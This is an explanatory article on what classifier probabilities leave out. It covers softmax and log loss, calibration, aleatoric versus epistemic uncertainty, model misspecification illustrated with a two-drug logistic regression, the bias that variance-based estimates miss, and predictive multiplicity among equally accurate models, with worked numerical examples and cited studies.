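# What classifier probabilities leave out: uncertainty from the choice of model and from measurement error in the inputs

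## What a classifier's probabilities mean and what they take for granted

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it may classify a photograph as cat or dog, a heart trace as normal or abnormal rhythm, or the light that a satellite picks up from a patch of ground as forest or cropland. In machine learning, developers fit the rule that connects inputs to classes to examples instead of writing it themselves. They choose a kind of model, supply many examples whose classes they already have, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the outputs fit the examples.

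Most such classifiers output a probability for each class. Together, these probabilities form the predictive distribution for that input. People tend to read it as a measure of doubt, treating 0.99 for forest as settled but 0.55 as uncertain. The probabilities depend on two assumptions: that the developers picked a kind of model able to represent the true relation between inputs and classes, and that the instrument measured the input correctly. If either assumption is false, the classifier still outputs probabilities in the same format, often with the same apparent confidence.

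### From an input to probabilities

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic and produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax, a function with no learned parameters, then turns the logits into probabilities. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) write a classifier this way, as a learned function from inputs to logits followed by the softmax.

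The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network gives one satellite pixel logits of 2.0 for forest, 1.0 for cropland and 0.1 for grassland. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which add up to 11.212. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.659 for forest, 0.242 for cropland and 0.099 for grassland.

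The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities also sum to one for any input, so if a pixel shows open water, which is not one of the classes, the classifier still divides the probability among forest, cropland and grassland.

### Why training pushes the outputs towards true frequencies

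During training, a loss function scores each prediction against the known class. The usual choice is log loss, often called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the pixel above is forest, the loss is −ln 0.659, or 0.417. If it is grassland, the loss is 2.317. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

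If, among many pixels with identical readings, 70% are forest, 20% cropland and 10% grassland, a network that outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for them has an average loss of 0.802. Outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 raise the average to 0.972, because each cropland or grassland pixel then adds a larger loss. Outputs of one third each raise it to 1.099. The average loss is lowest when the outputs match the true frequencies.

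The general proof splits the average log loss into the entropy of the true frequencies, which the network cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the true frequencies and the outputs. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two agree, so the average loss is lowest only when the outputs match the true frequencies. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) derive the result this way in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives log loss as the standard example.

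However, the guarantee applies only to the best of all possible functions, given unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers search only a restricted model family, and that this family is unlikely to contain the true function, a situation called misspecification. The family consists of the functions that the chosen architecture, feature set and training recipe can produce.

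A classifier's probabilities also depend on how common each class was in the training data. Duarte and colleagues warn that physicists often train on equal numbers of signal and background events, although real signals may be very rare or may not exist. Suppose a classifier trained on such a balanced set outputs 0.9 for signal, and that this is correct for the balanced set. The evidence in the input favours signal by nine to one. If only one event in a hundred is a signal in actual use, Bayes' theorem turns those odds into nine to ninety-nine, and the correct probability is about 0.08.

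### The prediction one would want

A prediction that allowed for every doubt about the model and the input would average over all the possibilities, each weighted by its plausibility:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_M p(M | D) ∫∫ p(y | z, θ, M) p(θ | D, M) p(z | x) dθ dz

Here y is the class, x the instrument's reading, D the training data, M a model family, θ a setting of its parameters, and z the true input behind the reading. The factor p(y | z, θ, M) is what a particular network would output if it received the true input. The other factors weight each family by its plausibility given the data, p(M | D), each parameter setting within a family by p(θ | D, M), and each true input that could have produced the reading by p(z | x).

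Each weight has its own literature. Averaging over parameters is the core of Bayesian machine learning, and Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give that integral as the standard form of a Bayesian prediction. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) notes that this integral is conditional on one architecture, and also averages over architectures. The idea of a separate true input comes from errors-in-variables, an old branch of statistics. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (2025) applies it to classifiers by treating every measured input as an unknown true value plus an error.

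An ordinary classifier replaces all three averages with single choices, which leaves only one term of the sum. It uses one model family and one fitted parameter setting, and it treats the reading x as though it were z.

A small invented example shows the size of the effect. It has two plausible model families, A and B, each with two plausible parameter settings. The pixel's true reflectance either matches the reading (probability 0.7) or is somewhat higher (probability 0.3).

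| Family and setting | Weight | Probability of forest if the reading is right | Probability of forest if the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first setting | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| A, second setting | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B, first setting | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B, second setting | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The weighted average of the table's eight terms is 0.76. Developers who deploy only family A with its first setting get an output of 0.95, although that term has a weight of only 0.21 in the average. Leaving out the other seven terms can also lower the output, as with family B and its second setting, which would give 0.70.

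Accounting for one source of uncertainty does not account for the others. A Bayesian neural network averages over parameters but still takes the noisy measurement as its input, and *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) argues that such averaging cannot correct a bias that comes from the inputs. The sum over M includes only the model families that someone has listed.

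Treating the reading as the true input does less harm when the training readings had errors of the same kind and size as the readings in use. The network then learns how often each class occurs given a reading, and those frequencies already average over the true inputs that could have produced it. But a standard network does not respond to a change in the error. If haze makes today's reading much less reliable than usual, the network still gives the output it would give for the same numbers on a clear day.

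Duarte and colleagues recommend that physicists regard a trained network as a fixed function, rather than average over possible networks, and treat the choice of architecture like any other choice in an analysis. Physicists would then measure the function's error rates on simulated or control data and propagate the uncertainty in the data through it. Duarte and colleagues also argue that a prior distribution over a deep network's weights is hard to justify, since nobody has much insight into those parameters. Their policy is reasonable where good control samples exist, but it leaves the probability for a single case as incomplete as before.

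### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true class probabilities. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler: repeated measurements of a table differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler less noisy. His example of epistemic uncertainty is a network trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats but would improve with more pictures of cats.

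The probability in that definition depends on which inputs have been measured. A die roll is pure chance to someone who has measured nothing, but Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that someone who had measured every relevant physical quantity could predict it.

A single probability cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose forest is coded as 1 and anything else as 0, and two parameter settings are equally plausible. If both give forest a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the variance of the outcome is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and total variance are the same, but the aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p), is only 0.09. The remaining 0.16 is the variance between the two settings, which is epistemic. Haußmann and colleagues use the same decomposition,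 the law of total variance, for predictions in general.

Anyone who trained only one network in the second situation would see either 0.9 or 0.1, with no sign that an equally good fit gives the opposite answer. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore hold that softmax outputs capture only aleatoric uncertainty. More precisely, the outputs estimate that uncertainty, and the estimate can be wrong.

Some researchers dispute the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that the literature uses each term for several distinct mathematical quantities, and Gruber and colleagues argue that the sources of uncertainty do not always divide into these two types. Haußmann and colleagues keep the terms but note that the boundary between them often depends on the model, because a richer model can account for some of what would count as noise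 in a simpler one.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases. For example, about 40% of all the pixels to which it gives a 0.4 probability of forest are forest.

The most common summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top class. In each bin the evaluator takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, ignoring the sign, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Take 100 predictions:

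| Average confidence in the bin | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.07. This figure doesn't show that the classifier is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the last.

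The measure is also somewhat fragile. Valdenegro-Toro notes that evaluators set the number of bins by hand, and Błasiok and colleagues point out that the measure is discontinuous. Suppose half of all inputs always belong to class 1 and the other half never do. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs shift to 0.51 for the first half and 0.49 for the second, the predictions improve slightly, but the calibration error jumps from zero to 0.49.

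A classifier can be calibrated and still be uninformative about individual cases. If one patient in ten has a disease, a classifier that outputs 0.1 for every patient is calibrated but useless for telling which patients have it. A calibration score measures averages over a particular set of cases, so a good score may not hold at a different hospital or with a different sensor.

Log loss often produces good calibration in practice. Błasiok and colleagues report that recent image and language networks are surprisingly well calibrated, but the previous generation of image classifiers was not. They attribute this to the older networks fitting small datasets perfectly, so that lowering the loss on the training examples no longer lowered it on new ones.

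### Five sources of uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, offers a finer list than the two-way split. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, work mainly at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. They name five sources, each of which has a place in the formula above:

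1. Training data. The measurements and labels in the examples contain errors. Satellite reflectance, for instance, depends on an imperfect estimate of the aerosols in the air, and some pixels carry the wrong land-cover label. Such errors distort D, and with it the weights on parameters and families.
2. Class assignment. The chosen inputs may not be enough to settle the class, so that the same values can arise from both cropland and grassland. This is the spread in p(y | z, θ, M).
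3. Choice of model. Developers usually select a family by its test performance, with no theory to say that it is the right one. This is p(M | D).
4. Model parameters. Limited data and imperfect optimisation leave the best setting in doubt. This is p(θ | D, M).
5. New input data. The reading that the classifier receives in use has its own measurement error. This is p(z | x).

Bilson and colleagues apply the list to two cases. In the first, they classified land cover in a 20 by 20 kilometre area of Scotland with a simple statistical model that treats the readings in each class as a multivariate bell curve. Their method explicitly models four of the five sources, within a family of models fixed in advance. They trained it on a tenth of the 2020 pixels, then tested it on the rest and on pixels from 2021. Between the 2020 and 2021 tests, the error rate rose from 1.2% to 5.7%. Log loss, on a scale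 where 1 means no better than quoting the overall share of each class, rose from 0.08 to 0.57. The probabilities therefore got worse faster than the choice of class did, and the 2021 predictions still showed high certainty. The test was also an easy one, because the researchers had kept only pixels with stable land cover that an earlier classifier had labelled with more than 95% confidence.

The second case is detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from the optical pulse sensors in wearable devices. Bilson and colleagues trained a deep network on recordings from 110 patients and tested it on 24 others. In their account, the network's own probabilities include the uncertainty from the training data, the class assignment and the new input data. They added the uncertainty about the network's parameters with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with randomly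 chosen weights set to zero.

The error rate was 21%, and log loss on the same scale was 0.87. If the two classes were equally common in the test set, as they roughly were in the data as a whole, a calibrated classifier with that error rate would have had a log loss of 0.74 or lower. So the probabilities were probably miscalibrated even after the correction, though we cannot tell from the log loss in which direction.

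Bilson and colleagues themselves identify two gaps in Monte Carlo dropout. It ignores uncertainty about the choice of model, which they say is usual in machine learning, so its results are reliable only if the developers chose an adequate type of model. It also does not explicitly model uncertainty in the inputs. Some methods for deep networks do, but the researchers judged that these would require too much computation for a heart-rhythm dataset of more than 100,000 recordings.

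## How a wrong model family escapes the reported uncertainty

Suppose doctors test two drugs, A and B, against the same illness. The recovery rate is 10% among patients who take neither drug, 90% among those who take only A, and 90% among those who take only B. The drugs cancel each other out, so a patient who takes both has only a 10% chance of recovery, but the data don't show this because nobody in the study took both.

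An analyst fits a logistic regression, the standard simple classifier for a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up one term per input to get the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of recovery) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B

The odds are the probability of recovery divided by the probability of no recovery. A is 1 if the patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for drug B. A two-class softmax gives the same probability if its logits differ by this sum, so the model is an ordinary softmax classifier with a very small model family.

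A recovery rate of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 90% means odds of 9, so each drug multiplies the odds by 81. The formula has no term for an interaction between the drugs, so for a patient who takes both, the model multiplies the odds by 81 twice, giving 1/9 × 81 × 81 = 729. Odds of 729 correspond to a probability of 729/730, or 99.86%.

The uncertainty about the three parameters hardly changes this answer. In a group of n patients with recovery rate r, the estimated log odds have a variance of about 1/(n × r × (1 − r)). With 10,000 patients per group, each variance is 1/900. The prediction for both drugs is the log odds for A plus the log odds for B minus the log odds for no drug, so the three variances add up to 1/300, and the standard error is 0.058. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of ln 729, from 6.48 to 6.70, which corresponds to probabilities of about 99.85%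 to 99.88%.

A second analyst gives each of the four groups its own recovery probability, with a prior that treats the four as independent. The data then carry no information about the fourth group, so its posterior equals its prior. Any prior symmetric around one half has an average of 50%, and a uniform prior gives a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%. Both models fit the recorded patients equally well, so testing them on more patients from the same three groups would not show which to trust.

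The 50% answer depends on the prior as well as on the larger family. Adding an interaction term b₃AB to the first formula also lets the fourth value vary independently of the other three. But if the analyst gives b₃ a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the prediction for both drugs is still about 99%, because additive effects are the most likely case under that prior.

### More data narrows the interval around the wrong answer

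Collecting more patients in the three observed groups makes the first analyst more certain:

| Patients per observed group | 95% interval for recovery with both drugs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.58% to 99.96% |
| 10,000 | 99.85% to 99.88% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.861% to 99.865% |

Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that, under certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates when the truth lies outside the model family. It concentrates near the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is also the member with the lowest expected log loss. If one member's expected log loss is 0.001 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by a factor of roughly e^10, or 22,000, after 10,000 cases. Eventually almost all the weight lies on the best member and its close neighbours, and the parameter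 uncertainty vanishes.

The approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best member of the model family, and it stays the same no matter how large the sample is. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows.

Which member is best depends on who is in the data. In the original trial, the additive family has a member that matches all three observed groups exactly, so the approximation error is zero for that population. It appears only when doctors start to prescribe both drugs together, which is a distribution shift. But including such patients in the trial doesn't necessarily fix the model. The table gives the best additive fit with unlimited data, when the remaining patients are split equally among the other three groups:

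| Share of patients taking both drugs | Predicted recovery, no drug | Predicted recovery, one drug | Predicted recovery, both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 99.86% |
| 1% | 12.7% | 87.3% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True rates | 10% | 90% | 10% |

In a trial of 100,000 patients with the proportions in the second row, 1,000 would take both drugs and about 900 of those would not recover. The best additive model still gives these patients a 99.7% chance of recovery, because lowering that figure would worsen its fit to the other 99,000. When the four groups are the same size, the model predicts 50% for everyone. With 10,000 patients per group, its 95% interval is 49.2% to 50.8%, although no group has a recovery rate near 50%.

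When the model is correct, a 95% Bayesian interval from a large sample covers the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets. Jewson explains that this no longer holds when the model is misspecified, even if the interval only has to cover the best member of the family. The posterior's width depends on the model's assumptions about the noise, which no longer match how much the estimate varies from one dataset to the next. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that such intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

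The posterior also does not always settle on the best model in the family. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted linear models that assume constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more parameters.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, called the learning rate, which gives the data less weight. This can repair that failure, but it doesn't help much with the two drugs. A learning rate of 0.1 makes 10,000 patients count as 1,000, but the interval only widens to 99.80–99.90% and is still centred on the wrong value.

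### Why the model's outputs do not contain its bias

Statisticians have an old way of dividing up a model's expected error. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh dataset and from a new random start. For a network that predicts a number, the expected squared error at one input is then

noise variance + (truth − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions

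If the true value is 10, the noise variance is 4, and the networks predict 13 on average with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, where 9 is the squared bias. Comparing the networks with one another reveals only their variance of 1.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, apply this split to uncertainty estimates in machine learning. They use a general version that also covers log loss. Its noise term is the entropy of the true class probabilities, and its bias and variance terms are divergences between probability distributions. They count both bias and variance as epistemic uncertainty.

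In their account, bias consists of the approximation error and estimation bias, which is a systematic deviation of the average fitted model from the best member of the family. Estimation bias comes from training on limited data and from regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a network from fitting its examples too closely, such as penalising large weights or stopping the training early. Regularisation reduces variance, because the fitted network depends less on accidents of the dataset, but it usually adds bias. A method that estimates epistemic uncertainty from variance alone can therefore give a lower estimate just because the developers regularised more.

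Standard methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the variance among a collection of plausible predictions, produced for example by training several networks. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no such estimate can include the bias, because these methods have no access to the true distribution.

The two drugs' effects might add up in the log odds, in which case 99.86% of patients who take both recover, or they might cancel, in which case 10% do. A trial of the three observed groups produces the same data either way, so the analyst fits the same model and calculates the same interval, and no calculation on the model's outputs can distinguish the two cases. The bias for patients taking both drugs is zero if the effects add up and almost 90 percentage points if they cancel.

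Labelled data can reveal that the model family is wrong if they come from the right cases. For example, if nine out of ten patients who took both drugs did not recover, that would be enough to discredit a predicted 99.86% chance of recovery. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of safety-critical systems assess bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge.

### How bias passes for noise

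Some of the bias does show up in the model's outputs, but under the wrong name. Many networks that predict a number have two outputs, a prediction m and a variance s for the noise around it. Suppose an observation y is the true value f plus noise e, where e has mean zero and variance σ². For a fixed prediction m, the expected squared residual on new data is

E[(y − m)²] = E[(f − m + e)²] = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)E[e] + E[e²] = (f − m)² + σ²

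The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Training typically minimises the average of (y − m)²/(2s) + ½ ln s, which is lowest when s equals the average squared residual. So the network's estimate of the noise variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. If m is the average over many trained networks, that squared error equals the squared bias. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a prediction that is off by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.51.

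Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derived this result in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, and Jiménez and colleagues build on it. The main text of *Position* writes the squared error as (y − m)², which would count the noise twice if y is the noisy observation, but the appendix version agrees with the derivation above. However, a network that has memorised its training examples can underestimate the noise instead, because its residuals on them are very small.

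Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a problem with one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise has variance x⁴. Below x = 0.4 the function swings up and down more than seven times with little noise, while above 0.4 it is smooth but the noise is large. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of ten networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They used the spread between the networks' predictions as the epistemic estimate and the average of their learned variances as the aleatoric estimate.

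On the left side, regularisation kept the networks from following the swings, so they made systematic errors. The aleatoric estimate there was high, although the true noise was close to zero. The epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks all made much the same mistake. An engineer reading these outputs would conclude that the left side is inherently noisy and that more data would not help, even though the function there is almost perfectly predictable.

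With 100 training examples, the ensemble's bias averaged 0.147 over the test points and its epistemic variance averaged 0.007. Jiménez and colleagues compare these figures directly, although a variance is in squared units. Squaring the bias gives about 0.022, still three times the variance. With 500 examples, the bias fell to 0.100 and the variance to 0.004.

Of the eight other methods that Jiménez and colleagues tested with 100 examples, five gave a variance below the square of their average bias. The other three gave a variance above the squared bias, and for two of these, both approximations to a full Bayesian network, it was above 2. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the function. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, but these cases show that an estimate can also be far too high.

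Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew which true functions remained plausible given the data. They could therefore calculate each trained predictor's expected loss over those functions, including the effect of bias. Most of the 17 methods they tested also missed the predictors' bias, because their estimates tracked the variance of the plausible functions more closely than this expected loss. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, a family of flexible statistical models, came closest to the correct values.

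### When a wrong family is too uncertain

All of this might suggest that a wrong family makes a classifier overconfident. The additive model of four equal groups, which predicted 50% where the truth was 10% or 90%, already shows otherwise. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, provide a way to keep the two faults apart. They compare a model's probabilities q with the true probabilities p through two quantities, each averaged over the inputs:

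- Grounding is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q ln(q/p). It grows as the model puts probability on outcomes that are in truth unlikely.
- The uncertainty gap is the entropy of q minus the entropy of p. A negative gap means that the model is more confident than the truth warrants, and a positive gap means that it is less confident.

Alamri and colleagues call the sum of the two the subjective risk gap. It is the average surprise, under the true probabilities, of outcomes drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, minus the average surprise of real outcomes. The sum alone can mislead because a positive grounding term can hide a negative uncertainty gap.

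A model can also have the right amount of uncertainty and the wrong beliefs. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model outputs 0.3, both have the same entropy and the uncertainty gap is zero, but the grounding term is 0.34. For the two drugs the figures are:

| Case | Model's probability of recovery | True probability | Grounding | Uncertainty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient taking both drugs, none in the data | 0.9986 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.31 |
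| Any patient, four equal groups in the data | 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.51 | +0.37 |

Alamri and colleagues tested the decomposition on a simulated problem with two inputs and two classes, where they knew the true probabilities. The log odds were 3 sin(2x₁) + 2x₂ − ½x₁x₂, so the boundary between the classes was a wavy curve. They compared a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which can represent this function closely, with a logistic regression, whose boundary is always a straight line. For each training set size, they ran the experiment 100 times with new data.

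With few examples, the network was overconfident and far from the truth. More data brought it closer and made it less certain, until its grounding term and uncertainty gap both approached zero. The logistic regression levelled off at the values for the best straight-line model, where both terms stayed above zero. Its positive uncertainty gap means that this model, from the wrong family, was too uncertain on average.

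That result was almost inevitable. In any family that allows all the logits to be multiplied by a constant, such as logistic regression or ordinary neural networks, slightly changing that constant at the best member cannot lower the expected log loss. The derivative with respect to the constant is therefore zero, so the average of Σ q z over the inputs equals the average of Σ p z, where z stands for the logits. The expected log loss is the average of ln Σ e^z − Σ p z, and the entropy of the model's outputs is the average of ln Σ e^z − Σ q z, so the expected log loss equals the entropy of the outputs. No model can have an expected log loss below the entropy of the true probabilities, so the best member's outputs have at least that much entropy on average, and its uncertainty gap equals its approximation error.

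So if a softmax classifier is overconfident on average in the population it was trained on, the cause is the fitting, for instance too little data, rather than the limits of the model family. But the argument applies only to the average, and only in that population. In the trial where 1% of patients took both drugs, the best additive model is slightly underconfident overall, yet it gives that 1% a 99.7% chance of recovery when only 10% of them will recover. The argument also doesn't apply to kinds of patients that the trial left out.

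In a second experiment, Alamri and colleagues varied the width of the network's hidden layers from 1 to 64 units. With 20,000 training examples, networks with one or two units per layer were far from the truth and too uncertain, and both faults disappeared as the width grew. More data would not have reduced the narrow networks' extra uncertainty, so the usual two-way split would have classed it as aleatoric, even though widening the network removed it.

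With only 200 examples, the networks became steadily more confident as they grew wider, and the widest were overconfident. The grounding term was smallest at an intermediate width. On one training set, the networks of width 2 and width 64 were equally far from the truth by this measure, although the first was underconfident and the second overconfident.

### Whether large networks avoid the problem

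Some researchers have seen misspecification mainly as a problem for regression, where a model predicts a number. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, point out that most regression networks assume a bell curve around the prediction. They add that giving the network more capacity doesn't change that assumption.

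One example is a car approaching a point where the lane splits in two. Suppose half of the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. The best-fitting bell curve is centred at zero, so the car drives between the lanes. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of that centre is only 0.2 degrees. A network that also learns the variance gets the spread right, but its most probable angle is still zero.

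Cervera and colleagues ran a simplified version with one input and two possible outcomes, and added a Bayesian treatment of the parameters. The estimated epistemic uncertainty vanished within the range of the training data because the model had found the correct average. They got good results only from a more flexible model that could represent two peaks.

Cervera and colleagues think classification needs only minimal assumptions, because a softmax can represent any set of class probabilities for a single input. They recognise that this depends on the network behind the softmax being flexible enough. The logistic regression for the two drugs shows why. It can also output any probability for any one group, but it is wrong about how the groups' probabilities are related, and a softmax does not correct this kind of error.

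A large enough network can provably approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the approximation error then disappears, but argue that the estimation bias remains because developers always train on finite data and with some regularisation. Their example supports this, since the trained networks failed to follow a curve with seven or eight swings even though a network with a few hundred units can represent one.

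The objection is right when data are plentiful. The wide networks trained on 20,000 examples came very close to the truth, though on a problem with only two inputs. With scarce data, such as 200 examples, the reply is right, but estimation bias is less persistent than approximation error because it usually shrinks with more data, as it did in the deep ensemble. Developers can also detect it if they have enough labelled test cases. *Position* therefore has better support for its claim that variance-based estimates omit bias than for its suggestion, based on a one-dimensional example, that there is little hope for larger problems.

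Neither argument helps with predictions for the patient who takes both drugs. A large network can represent a 10% recovery rate for that group, but nothing in the data from the three observed groups indicates that rate, and the network's prediction will depend on its architecture and training procedure. Jewson cautions that misspecification remains possible even in some very complex models.

Greater flexibility also has a drawback. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, note that restrictive families can be "confidently wrong", while in an expressive family several members may fit the training data perfectly. They studied small networks and allowed only a finite set of values for the inner weights, so that they could calculate the Bayesian prediction exactly. Among settings constructed to fit the training data equally well, some gave clearly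 different predictions for a new input. The spread of those predictions did not shrink when they increased the amount of data and the network size in proportion.

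## Models that score alike and disagree on new cases

Developers usually choose between models by comparing their accuracy on a test set, a batch of labelled cases kept out of training. Two models with the same score can still disagree about many individual cases, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The features divide the cases into four groups of 25, and a case is positive only if it has exactly one of the features. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four linear classifiers reach this maximum of 75% accuracy, each getting a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same label from all four.

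Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity, the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions. They start from a baseline model, normally the one that developers would deploy. Another model competes with it if its error rate is higher by no more than a chosen tolerance. They propose two measures:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases whose label at least one competing model would change.
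- Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if developers replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

### A test with 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital tests four models that sort 1,000 patients into high and low risk. Each model mislabels 100 patients, so all four are 90% accurate. Model A is the baseline, and the tolerance is zero.

| Model | Labels that differ from A's | A wrong, other model right | A right, other model wrong |
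|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 20 |

If no patient appears in more than one row, the ambiguity is (60 + 80 + 40)/1,000, or 18%. The discrepancy is 8%, which comes from model C. The label for 180 patients depends on which model the hospital deploys. Accuracy gives no reason to choose one model over another, because each model's extra correct answers exactly offset its extra mistakes.

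With two classes, two models can disagree about a patient only if one of them is wrong. Model A and any one competitor make 200 mistakes in total, so the discrepancy cannot exceed 20%. Marx and colleagues prove that, in general, the discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. Their 100-case example reaches that limit, with an error rate of 25% and a discrepancy of 50%. Ambiguity can exceed this limit because each additional model may change the labels of different patients.

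A small difference in scores would not show which model is better either. Suppose model B made 90 mistakes to A's 100 and still disagreed with A on 60 patients. B would be right on 35 of them and A on 25. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 60 tosses give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance above zero because a model that scores slightly worse in testing may perform better in use.

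These measures count labels, but a probability can change a lot without changing the label. If one model gives a patient a 0.55 risk and another gives 0.95, both may label the patient high risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore defines ambiguity for probabilities as the share of cases whose estimated risk changes by at least a set amount under some competing model. The paper also points out that ambiguity is useful in practice because it equals the share of cases a system would leave unanswered if it declined to answer whenever a competing model gave a conflicting prediction. For the hospital, that would be 180 of the 1,000 patients.

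### How much real models disagree

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in the COMPAS dataset, a set of records of US defendants compiled by the news organisation ProPublica and used to predict who will reoffend. A linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it on over 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, the prediction depended on which classifier was chosen from all those within 1% of the best one's accuracy.

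To measure ambiguity, the researchers searched, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite label. If its error rate was within the tolerance, they counted the person as ambiguous. The 44% is therefore a worst case, which includes people on whom nearly all good models agree. Developers who retrained their model a few times would probably see fewer labels change.

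*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines neural networks that differ because of randomness in their training. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many good models that give different accounts of the same data.) Among networks of similar accuracy, the ambiguity reached about 50% on one dataset but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The study also calculates, for each case, the share of network pairs that give different labels. If only one of 100 networks labels a case differently, the pairwise disagreement is 2%, but the case still counts fully towards the ambiguity.

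Networks trained with shuffled data or dropout were more accurate on average, and agreed with each other more often, than networks trained without this randomness.

An exact calculation may require an enormous number of models, but a small set may be enough for an estimate. In one comparison, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found nearly the same ambiguity with a small set of models as with roughly two million. The small set has to be diverse, so the study varies both the training data and the parameters.

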